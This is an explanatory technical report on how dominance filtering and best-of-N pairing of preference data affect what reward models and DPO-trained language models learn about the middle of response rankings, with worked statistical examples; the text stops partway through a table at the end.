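# Dominance filtering of preference data and learned gradations of value

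## What is dominance filtering, and what does it remove?

Dominance filtering keeps only the items that won every comparison they were in with others in their group. In language model training, the items are responses to a prompt, and each comparison is a judgment about which of two responses is better. Developers use these judgments to train a model toward what people prefer. Keeping only the undefeated responses removes the comparisons among all the others, which are the direct evidence of how a decent answer differs from a mediocre one.

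The name is a descriptive label, since the practice has no settled term. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "dominance filtering" for a related rule that keeps a pair of responses only when 15 separate criteria all favor the same one. The two filters remove different things.

### How developers make and use preference data

A language model picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different responses. To collect preference data, developers sample several responses and ask a judge (a person or another model) which is better. When the judge compares two responses, the result is a preference pair, with one response marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers rely on comparisons because relative judgments are often easier to obtain than well-calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*).

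OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard historical example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked sampled responses, and the researchers used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher.

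A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model was trained on all of them, including the seventh-best response paired with the eighth-best.

To turn pairs into scores, reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

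P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, of winning. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, a difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.50. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. During training, the loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. Here the loss is 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if B wins. With a gap of 1, the weaker response should win roughly one judgment in four, and the frequency of these upsets determines the size of the gap.

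Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the language model as a reference and let the change in a response's probability play the part of its score. For a single pair, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write it in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, the margin is

β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

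where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the frozen copy, and β a constant that the developer sets. Training passes this margin through the same logistic function and pushes it up. DPO needs nothing but pairs, and many public datasets contain nothing else. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, who compared five open DPO datasets, observe that some hold bare pairs with no ranking behind them, which leaves it unclear how much better the chosen response was.

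### Four responses, six comparisons

Four responses to one prompt, ranked from A (best) to D (worst), give six comparisons: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. B and C are middle-ranked, meaning that each beats at least one response and loses to at least one other. Dominance filtering keeps A. Which comparisons remain depends on how the developer then uses A. Two other common filters, which people easily confuse with dominance filtering, leave different sets of comparisons.

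| Practice | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every pair in the ranking | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Keep only the winning text | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Pair the winner with a random loser | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | lost | lost | lost |
| Pair the winner with the worst loser | lost | lost | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Keep pairs on which three annotators agree | 41% | 69% | 86% | 41% | 69% | 41% |
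| Keep pairs where one response is at least as good on every criterion | lost | kept | kept | lost | kept | kept |

The last two rows depend on numbers invented for the illustration, which appear below.

**Keeping only the winning text** means training the model to imitate A, just as it would imitate an answer written by a person. The developer leaves B, C and D out of training, so no comparisons remain in the data. The reason is usually speed. Sampling N responses and returning the best one works well, but it requires N generations for every answer. Pukdee and colleagues list several projects that train a model on the winners instead, so that a single sample is about as good as the best of N.

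One method pairs the winner, A, as the chosen response with either a random loser or the worst of the group as the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues call the result best-of-N data and describe it as a common way to build preference datasets. B can still appear as the response rejected in favor of A, but never as the one chosen over C.

Current pipelines do this with small variations. *MINT* (2026) pairs the best-scoring and worst-scoring candidates at each conversational turn, and drops the turn if their scores are too close. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) filters more loosely. It sets a minimum score gap and keeps the four pairs with the widest gaps for each instruction. No response can appear in more than two of these pairs, so a single winner cannot fill all four places and a pair like B–D has some chance of being kept.

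Another filter keeps only the pairs on which all annotators agree. It tends to remove pairs with close scores, regardless of where they rank. Suppose A, B, C and D have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and three annotators judge each pair independently with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. They agree unanimously on A–D 86% of the time, on pairs two steps apart 69% of the time, and on neighbors only 41% of the time. The filter is exactly as likely to remove B–C as A–B, because both pairs are one step apart. Winner-only pairing, by contrast, removes middling pairs even when their scores are far apart.

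**Dominance filtering keeps only pairs where one response is better on every criterion.** It removes pairs that involve a trade-off between criteria. Suppose the judges rate accuracy and clarity out of five, and give A 5 and 4, B 3 and 5, C 4 and 2, and D 2 and 1. The totals put them in the order A, B, C, D. B is clearer but less accurate than both A and C, so the filter removes A–B and B–C. It keeps C–D because C is better on both criteria, although neither response is good. The usual rule is Pareto dominance, which *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as one response being at least as good as the other on every criterion and strictly better on at least one.

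This report uses "dominance filtering" to mean only winner-only text and winner-versus-loser pairing. Results about the other two practices partly apply to it, mostly where they concern close pairs or conflicting judgments.

### How much goes missing

In a complete ranking of K responses, K−1 pairs include the winner and (K−1)(K−2)/2 do not, so pairs without the winner make up (K−2)/K of the total. That is three of six pairs with four responses, 28 of 36 with nine (the largest group in InstructGPT), and 105 of 120 with sixteen. These figures assume that the developer pairs the winner with every loser. A pipeline that pairs only the best response with the worst retains one pair in 36 when it samples nine responses. Sampling more responses therefore improves the winner but increases the share of comparisons missing from the data. Pukdee and colleagues likewise find that larger samples leave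 intermediate comparisons underrepresented.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention (2026)* shows the alternative, a pipeline that compares every pair of candidates for each question and discards only ties. It made 3,600 comparisons, six for each combination of question and retrieved context, and kept 1,220. Although this removed about two thirds of the comparisons, the pipeline still keeps pairs of middling answers when one is clearly better than the other.

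Whether a response is undefeated also depends on which pairs are compared and on noise in the judgments. If the judges compare only A with B and C with D, then C is undefeated too, although it ranks third. With the scores used above and one noisy judgment per pair, A wins all three of its comparisons only 61% of the time, and B wins all of its comparisons 17% of the time. In about one group in five, no response is undefeated, so a strict filter would discard the whole prompt.

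Xu and colleagues measured a similar fragility in a different filter, one that drops any response scoring above the group average on one reward and below it on another. When they kept the same responses but enlarged the surrounding group from 4 to 64, the decision to keep or drop changed for 16% of the responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Of the dropped responses, 88% with two rewards and 87% with three could still be clearly ranked against at least one other response in their group. The experiments used models that call software tools, and the filter targets responses with conflicting scores rather than dominated ones, but in general, removing a response should also discard every comparison it took part in, including some clear ones.

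### Filters in documented pipelines

Consensus filters are the easiest kind to find in published work. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label each pair of outputs against a written criterion, across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. They removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators reached no consensus. They kept pairs that the annotators agreed were ties, so a pair wasn't removed just for being close. The filtering produced a benchmark of 3,725 pairs for testing reward models, not data for training them. Because the benchmark leaves out pairs that divided the annotators, a reward model could handle such cases badly without lowering its score.

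Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered training data on a far larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million. They used no human annotators for most of the pool. Instead, they trained a "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs, and kept an unverified pair if its existing label matched the gold model's prediction and also matched either a panel of language-model judges or their best current reward model. Agreement among models that a label is correct is weak evidence about whether people would disagree on the pair.

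Liu and colleagues took some of the 14 million pairs they had discarded, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added the pairs to the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Other pipelines combine several filters. In *MIRA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a video generator on clips of hands handling objects. They score each group of candidate clips on image quality, 3D geometry and consistency of motion. The chosen clip must be the best on at least two of the three scores and the worst on none, and the rejected clip must be the worst on at least two and the best on none. They discard any group that doesn't yield exactly one chosen and one rejected clip. From the groups they keep, they discard every clip between these two extremes.

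The share of pairs that pass the filter falls quickly as criteria are added. If criteria were independent coin flips, two would favor the same response in half of all pairs, and 15 would do so in one pair in 16,384. Real criteria correlate, so the loss is smaller, but when Tong and colleagues applied the strict rule to a training set of 20,000 prompts, they were left with fewer than 2,000 pairs. They had to loosen the rule to have enough data for a comparison.

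### Why developers filter

Dominance filtering is used partly because it reduces the work of judging and training. A judge can find the best of nine responses with eight comparisons, by comparing each new response with the best so far, whereas judging every pair takes 36. Smaller datasets also take less compute to train on. The mixture that Djuhera and colleagues built by filtering is 30% smaller than the best single dataset they tested, and it scored higher.

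The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI had screened, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over their five datasets and found that in four of them, its scores matched the recorded label in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of those mismatches must be the reward model's errors, but probably not all. More data does not automatically fix this. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs in an early version of their pipeline, the result was no better than their initial model.

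Filtering makes the labels more accurate. In the example with three annotators, a single annotator misjudges a pair of neighboring responses 27% of the time. When all three agree on such a pair, the label is wrong less than 5% of the time.

Filtering is also meant to make the training signal clearer. The turns that *MINT* drops because of their small score gap are typically greetings or plain factual exchanges, on which all the candidates behave alike, so a model probably gains little from them. Removing pairs on which criteria conflict is more debatable. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contain explicit conflicts, and *VC-Soup* (2026) treats pairs that improve one value but worsen another as a source of contradictory updates. Zhang and colleagues got better results from training on a 30% subset selected for consensus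 than from training on the full data, but *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found that excluding conflicting pairs lowered average reward in all nine of its settings.

Overfitting is no longer a strong reason to drop pairs. The pairs from a single ranking overlap heavily, since each of the K responses appears in K−1 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. They fixed this without discarding any pairs by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. This also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this grouping as typical practice.

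### Three things a model could lose

These reasons have little to do with the middle of the ranking. Developers drop the comparisons there because they want the winner, and whether this does any harm is an empirical question. No published experiment seems to have applied this exact filter and then measured how well the model distinguishes degrees of better and worse, so the evidence has to come from statistical theory and studies of similar practices.

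The simplest way to test whether a model has learned gradations of value is to check whether it scores the better of two new, middling responses higher. A model can pass an ordinary test that compares good answers with bad ones and still fail this one.

A model can rank responses correctly without being calibrated. It is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the favored response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. A model that scores A, B, C and D at 30, 20, 10 and 0 ranks them in the same order as one that scores them at 3, 2, 1 and 0. But the first model gives B a more than 99.99% chance of beating C, while the second gives it a 73% chance.

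The hardest case is the contested pair, on which annotators split because they value different things. Two responses of nearly equal quality can also produce a 60–40 split, so the vote count alone can't distinguish the two cases. If a dataset records the split as a soft label, a model has a chance to learn that people disagree. A hard label records only which response most annotators preferred, and a consensus filter removes the pair altogether.

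## What can a model still learn about the middle from winners?

A model can learn the order of middling responses from data in which every pair contains a winner, but it needs a lot of data, and the same or similar responses must appear in many groups. If the judge never makes mistakes, the model can't learn how much better one middling response is than another. If the data contain only winning responses, it can't learn their order either.

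Most of the relevant theory comes from two 2026 papers by Rattana Pukdee, Maria-Florina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon University. Their experiments only partly support the idea that more middling responses make better training data.

### The score that training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and don't assume that responses have true scores. Suppose a developer builds each pair by drawing the chosen response from one pool and, independently, the rejected response from another. With enough data, Bradley-Terry training then gives each response y the score

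score(y) = log( share of y among chosen responses / share of y among rejected responses )

plus a constant that cancels out in comparisons. Suppose response X makes up 6% of the chosen responses and 2% of the rejected ones, while response Y makes up 3% of each. Their scores are log 3, or 1.10, and 0. The gap of 1.10 gives X a 75% chance of beating Y. That matches the data, because the pair "X chosen, Y rejected" comes up three times as often (0.06 × 0.03) as the reverse (0.03 × 0.02).

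The score depends on how often a response is chosen and how often it is rejected, whatever it was paired with. A model can therefore learn the order of two responses even if filtering removes most or all of the direct comparisons between them.

If the two draws are not independent, for instance because someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry model may not fit the data. Training then finds the closest approximation the model allows. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one case where the model fits and one where it doesn't, with 131,072 comparisons each. The learned scores approached the same target in both, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

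### Winning texts alone

If the developer keeps only the winning texts, there are no rejected responses and so no ratio. The only information left is how often each response wins, which mixes how good the response is with how often the model produces it.

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and a bad one 35% of the time, and the developer keeps the better of two samples. The mediocre answer then makes up 78% of the winners, the bad one 12% and the excellent one 10%. Ranking the answers by their frequency among the winners would put the excellent one last.

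The winning texts alone don't contain the order of the answers, but it can be recovered with the help of the original model. Dividing each answer's share of the wins by its original share gives 1.95 for the excellent answer, 1.30 for the mediocre one and 0.35 for the bad one, which is the right order. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training a model to imitate the best of N samples, shows that ordinary fine-tuning on winners pulls the model toward the distribution of winners. A developer who keeps the original model could therefore, in principle, recover the order by dividing the fine-tuned model's probability for each response by the original model's. DPO uses the log of this ratio as a score.

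### Best-of-N pairs preserve the order

Pukdee and colleagues first study a simplified version of best-of-N data. The chosen response is the best of N samples, and the rejected response is one more sample, drawn independently from the same model. They assume that the judge always identifies the best response and that no two different responses are equally good.

Let F(y) be the chance that a random sample is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it is strictly worse. For y to be the best of N samples, all N must be no better than y, which has probability F(y)^N, and they must not all be strictly worse, which has probability F⁻(y)^N. So

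P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

and the learned score is log( P_BoN(y) / P_base(y) ), where P_base(y) is the chance of drawing y in a single sample.

The table applies this to four equally likely responses, ranked from A (best) to D (worst).

| Response | Share of wins, N = 2 | Share of wins, N = 4 | Score gap to the next response down, N = 2 | Score gap to the next response down, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
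| A | 44% | 68% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| B | 31% | 25% | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| C | 19% | 6% | 1.10 | 2.71 |
| D | 6% | 0.4% | – | – |

Every gap is positive, so the order is correct. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds for any N and any mix of candidates. The ratio P_BoN/P_base equals F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1), and both F and F⁻ rise with rank, so the ratio does too. At N = 2 the ratio is F + F⁻, which gives 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 from D up to A. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on these pairs would order every pair of responses correctly, including B and C.

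The model learns about the middle only from weak batches. B can win only when none of the samples is A, which happens in 56% of batches at N = 2, 32% at N = 4 and 10% at N = 8. If every batch contained exactly A, B, C and D, neither B nor C would ever win, so both would have a score of log 0 and the data would not rank them.

Pipelines that draw a single batch for each prompt are close to that situation, since long responses almost never repeat word for word. A reward model then has to learn that B is better than C from similar responses, for example because one like B won on another prompt and one like C lost. Reward models do generalize in this way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they do it well enough to rank the middle.

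### The spacing disappears

F and F⁻ depend only on how responses rank and how often the model produces them. Suppose D, C, B and A have true values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the values were instead 0, 2.8, 2.9 and 3, C would be nearly as good as A, but the same response would still win every batch. The two cases would produce identical data, so no training method could learn the difference from the data.

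Sessa and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. They asked what reward a model would have to maximize for its ideal output to match the best of N samples. The answer is essentially the logarithm of a response's rank quantile, which stays the same under any change to the true rewards that preserves their order. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which studies how best-of-N selection goes wrong when the scores are flawed, also notes that rescaling the scores without reordering them does not change which response wins.

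The learned gaps still have a pattern, but it reflects the candidates, not their value. When each possible response is very unlikely, the score is (N−1) log F plus a constant. At N = 4, moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile of the model's output adds 2.08 to the score, moving from the 50th to the 60th adds 0.55, and moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.32. This kind of data therefore stretches the bottom and compresses the top, rather than flattening the middle in particular. Sessa and colleagues observe that a reward of this shape pushes a model to avoid bad responses more than to seek very good ones.

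The spacing is completely lost only if the judge never errs. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model would pick B over C 73% of the time if their values were 2 and 1, but only 52% of the time if they were 2.9 and 2.8. Some information about the spacing would therefore remain, even in best-of-N data. How much remains in practice is unclear, and probably depends on how noisy the judge is among the top few candidates, since the winner usually comes from that group.

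Unfiltered comparisons are not a very good record of spacing either. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair, which can't show how often the weaker response would have won. Even the true win rates can mislead. Almost everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are near 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

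This matters when a model has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. They also prove that no algorithm that learns only from which response won can always find the model the developer would most prefer. They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 of these judgments. The amount was 6.34 in one example, where the worse response was a bare error message, and 0.13 in another, where both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative.

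A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained with ordinary DPO. The comparison favors the new method, because DPO training did not include the scale used in the test. Still, the result shows that the amounts were not pure noise.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example in which the lost spacing hides the best option. A model must choose one of three strategies to use on three different queries. One strategy ranks first on two queries and last on the third. Another ranks first on one query and last on the other two. The third, a compromise, ranks second on every query but has the highest total value. A standard method that adds up ranks picks the strategy that ranks first twice.

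Winner-only data would make this worse. A full set of rankings shows that the compromise never comes last, whereas a list of winners omits it. Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best achievable one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies it has. So a full ranking would preserve more of the evidence but would not solve the problem of spacing.

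### When winner and loser come from the same batch

Real pipelines take the rejected response from the same batch as the winner, so the winner is always the better of the two. In the simplified version, the extra sample can be better than the winner. With the four equally likely responses, this happens in 22% of draws at N = 2 and 10% at N = 4.

These apparently wrong pairs determine the size of the gaps. At N = 2, the data contain five pairs with B chosen over C for every three with C chosen over B, so B's win rate is 62.5%, which corresponds to the gap of 0.51 in the table. If both responses come from one batch, B wins every time it meets C. The order is clear, but no finite gap fits the data best, because training can always reduce the loss by moving the scores further apart. The gap then depends on whatever stops it from growing, such as a cap on the scores or the end of training. This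 is why Pukdee and colleagues could not derive a formula for pairs that match a winner with a random loser or with the worst loser.

They prove instead that, if the scores have a fixed limit, the result approaches that of the simplified version as N grows. When the loser is chosen at random, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N−1). When the loser is the worst response, the simplified version takes the best and worst responses from separate batches, and the difference shrinks exponentially. They conclude that the practical methods also recover the ranking approximately.

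This guarantee is weak for the middle. The theorem measures the difference as an average over the comparisons in the training data, and middling pairs become rare as N grows. In the four-response example with a random loser, B–C makes up 17% of the pairs at N = 2, 4.4% at N = 8 and 0.4% at N = 16. The average difference can therefore be small even when the gap between B and C is badly wrong. The fixed limit on scores is also awkward, because the gaps in the simplified version keep growing with N and eventually exceed any limit.

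### Wider margins, fewer connections

With a finite dataset, learned scores contain errors, and a pair ends up in the wrong order only if the error in its margin is larger than the margin itself. Larger batches help here. Pukdee and colleagues show that the margin between a better response y and a worse response y′ is

N log( F(y) / F(y′) )

plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. For B and C in the example, the margin rises from 0.51 at N = 2 to 1.47 at N = 4 and 3.21 at N = 8. The model therefore has more room for error, even on middling pairs.

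In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins with 16 artificial items and a small neural network. They spread the true scores out evenly without changing their order. With few comparisons, accuracy improved substantially, most of all on the pairs that had been closest together. Wider margins therefore help most with fine distinctions, as long as the data cover them.

The drawback of a larger N is lower connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. For any two scoring functions, we can calculate the average squared difference between their margins, once over the training pairs and once over the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the training figure to the test figure. If it is close to zero, two models can agree almost perfectly on the training data and still disagree about the test pairs, so the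 data can't show which model is right.

A fixed list of responses can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that are compared in the data. More frequent comparisons get thicker lines. Connectivity is then proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how hard it is to split the graph into separate pieces.

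As N grows, the drawing for a winner paired with an independent sample becomes a star, with A at the center and a line to each of the others, and the drawing for the best of one batch paired with the worst of another shrinks to a single line between A and D. The table gives the figures for the four-response example, on a scale where 1 means that all six pairs are compared equally often.

| | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Limit as N grows |
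|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and independent sample: draws that pair B with C | 12.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Winner and independent sample: connectivity | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best and worst of separate batches: draws that pair B with C | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Best and worst of separate batches: connectivity | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0 |

Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N. Their proof doesn't establish this for a winner paired with an independent sample, because only the lower bound shrinks exponentially, while the upper bound includes a term that doesn't shrink. In the example, connectivity levels off at half of what an even spread of comparisons would give, and the same is true of a star with any number of responses. Every response still has a link to A, so the data can in principle order B and C through their results against A. Pairing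 the best with the worst is more damaging, because it eventually leaves B and C with no links to anything.

Even the star is less informative than its connectivity suggests, because connectivity reflects how often two responses are compared but not how predictable the result is. At N = 8, A wins 90% of its comparisons with B, 99.6% of those with C and 99.998% of those with D. A model could order C and D through A only if the data included some of the rare pairs in which A was rejected. Real pipelines contain no such pairs, because the winner is always the better response.

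Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy. The part of the bound that comes from estimation error is proportional to

C / (N² k² λ)

where C falls as the dataset grows, k is a threshold for how far apart two responses must be in rank, and λ is the connectivity. A larger N helps through N² and hurts through λ. When labels are scarce, C is large and wide margins are worth the loss of coverage, so the researchers recommend a large N. When labels are cheap, they recommend a small N and more pairs.

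### Experiments on batch size

The clearest evidence that large batches can harm a model's ordering comes from artificial data. Pukdee and colleagues used the same kind of 16-item task and tested the model on all pairs equally, so middling pairs counted as much as any other. With few training pairs, larger batches gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. More data did not close the gap, as one would expect if the large batches had provided almost no data on some comparisons.

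In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues separated coverage from batch size by keeping the true scores fixed and changing only how they drew the rejected responses, from very poor ones to very good ones. At both extremes, connectivity fell to a small fraction of its peak. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. When they chose rejected responses to maximize connectivity, accuracy rose only on tasks where the margins were already wide.

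The disadvantage of large batches did not appear with real language model output. Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, generated responses with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and used an existing reward model as the judge. They then trained a simple new reward model on the resulting pairs. Larger batches again helped when there were few pairs. As the number of pairs grew, smaller batches caught up but never did better. Training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16, using half as many generated responses but four times as many labeled pairs. The pattern was broadly the same for three other base models.

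The researchers suggest that coverage mattered less here because the UltraFeedback test pairs are not spread evenly over all possible responses. That is plausible, and connectivity did fall with N on this dataset too. But it also means that we can learn little about the middle from this experiment. The result is a single accuracy figure for the whole test set, which could stay the same if a model became worse at middling pairs and better at easy ones. On this evidence, anyone who cares only about that test set has no reason to avoid large batches.

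A comparison of four public datasets gives some further evidence that coverage matters. Pukdee and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on UltraFeedback. Two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, emphasize safety, and a third, SHP, comes from Reddit discussions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
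|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but does better than both safety datasets, possibly because its connectivity is much higher. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only four datasets and they differ in many other ways. PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback does best, but the test also comes from it.

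### Does adding middling candidates help?

The formula for margins suggests a way to improve some distinctions without changing N. The margin between two responses grows faster when more of the model's output falls between them in rank. Pukdee and colleagues call this share of the output the "between mass" and recommend choosing candidates so that it is large for the comparisons that matter most. To separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, for example, a developer would want many candidates that are mediocre but not dangerous. These middling responses widen the margin between the responses on either side, so they are useful even if nobody compares them with one another.

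The researchers tested the idea by making responses in a chosen 30-percentile-point quality band more or less common among the candidates. They then drew batches of four candidates, paired each winner with a random loser, and trained reward models on 512 pairs.

The results on PKU-SafeRLHF fit the theory best. Adding low-scoring candidates, around the 15th percentile, gave the largest improvement, and removing them reduced accuracy. Adding high-scoring candidates, around the 85th percentile, substantially reduced accuracy. The researchers interpret the low-scoring candidates as mediocre responses between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

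On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose when the researchers removed candidates from the middle of the generator's range. The reward model had to tell a correct solution from the most convincing wrong one. The generator was already good at these problems, and its typical response scored about 25, the same as the average correct solution in the test. The wrong solutions averaged about 15. The middle of the generator's range was therefore higher than the middle of the test's range, and removing it left relatively more candidates with scores between those of the wrong and correct solutions. Adding high-scoring candidates lowered accuracy, as the theory predicts.

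The UltraFeedback results are the hardest to reconcile with keeping more of the middle. Adding candidates around the 30th, 50th or 85th percentile lowered accuracy, and removing candidates from the same region raised it. Pukdee and colleagues explain that a general-purpose test needs candidates spread across the quality range, so concentrating them in any one band is harmful. They acknowledge that the score distributions support this only weakly, because the worst-performing mix was only slightly more peaked than the best.

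The between-mass principle can fit all three results, but only once we know where the test pairs fall in the generator's range. Advice to add middling candidates would have been wrong on two of the three datasets. The experiments also did not restore the comparisons that dominance filtering removes. The researchers changed which responses entered the batches but still kept only pairs that included the winner, so an extra middling candidate usually entered the data as a rejected response or not at all.

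## How much more does a full ranking teach than the winner alone?

Under ideal conditions, a full ranking of four responses carries about 2.6 times as much information as the winner alone. The advantage grows with the number of responses and is largest for the responses in the middle and at the bottom. Language models trained on more than one pair per prompt tend to score higher on benchmarks, but experiments so far don't show that the order of the middling responses causes the improvement.

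### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. The judge picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If a, b, c and d are the exponentials of the scores of A, B, C and D, the ranking A, B, C, D has probability

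a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d)

With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the three factors are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, so the judge produces the correct order 31% of the time.

A developer who records only the winner keeps only the factor a/(a + b + c + d). B, C and D still appear in it, but only as responses the judge passed over. The developer loses the judge's choice of B over C and D, and of C over D.

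Han and Xu (2023) show in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* that fitting the model to winners alone sets the scores so that each item's expected number of wins matches its actual number. This leaves unranked any items that never win. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model matches each item's average rank instead, so it can also rank those items.

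The difference appears at the first training step. The table shows how strongly one group of four pushes each score up or down if the model starts with equal scores.

| Training data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Winner paired with each loser | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Winner paired with the worst loser | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
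| Plackett-Luce, full ranking | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Plackett-Luce, winner only | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

When the data contain only the winner's victories, training pushes B down as hard as it pushes D. B can recover only by winning in other groups. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which concerns image generators, similarly objects that when training uses isolated pairs, losing one noisy comparison can push a sample down even if it is strong compared with the other candidates.

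### Measuring the information

Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown number, here a score, from data. A judgment carries more information the harder its outcome is to predict. For a single pair, the information about the margin between the two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better response wins. That gives 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. After 100 judgments, the standard error of the estimated margin is at best about 0.2 for the even contest, 0.33 at 0.9 and 1.0 at 0.99.

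Comparing the best and worst responses is therefore a poor way to measure the distance between them. If A and D score 3 and 0, one judgment between them gives less than a quarter as much information about their margin as a judgment between neighbors gives about theirs. The label is more likely to be correct, though, which may matter more in training. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* got its best results from the pairs with the widest score gaps.

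The same formula works for larger groups. When a judge picks one response from several, the information about each response's score is again p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of picking that response. Suppose all K responses are equally good, so that each has a 1/K chance. Adding up the information about all K scores gives

K × (1/K) × (1 − 1/K) = (K − 1)/K

for the winner alone. A full ranking adds a choice among K − 1 responses, then one among K − 2, and so on down to two. For four responses, the three choices contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, or 1.92 in total. In general the total is K − H_K, where H_K is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

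| Responses | Winner alone | Full ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 2.6 |
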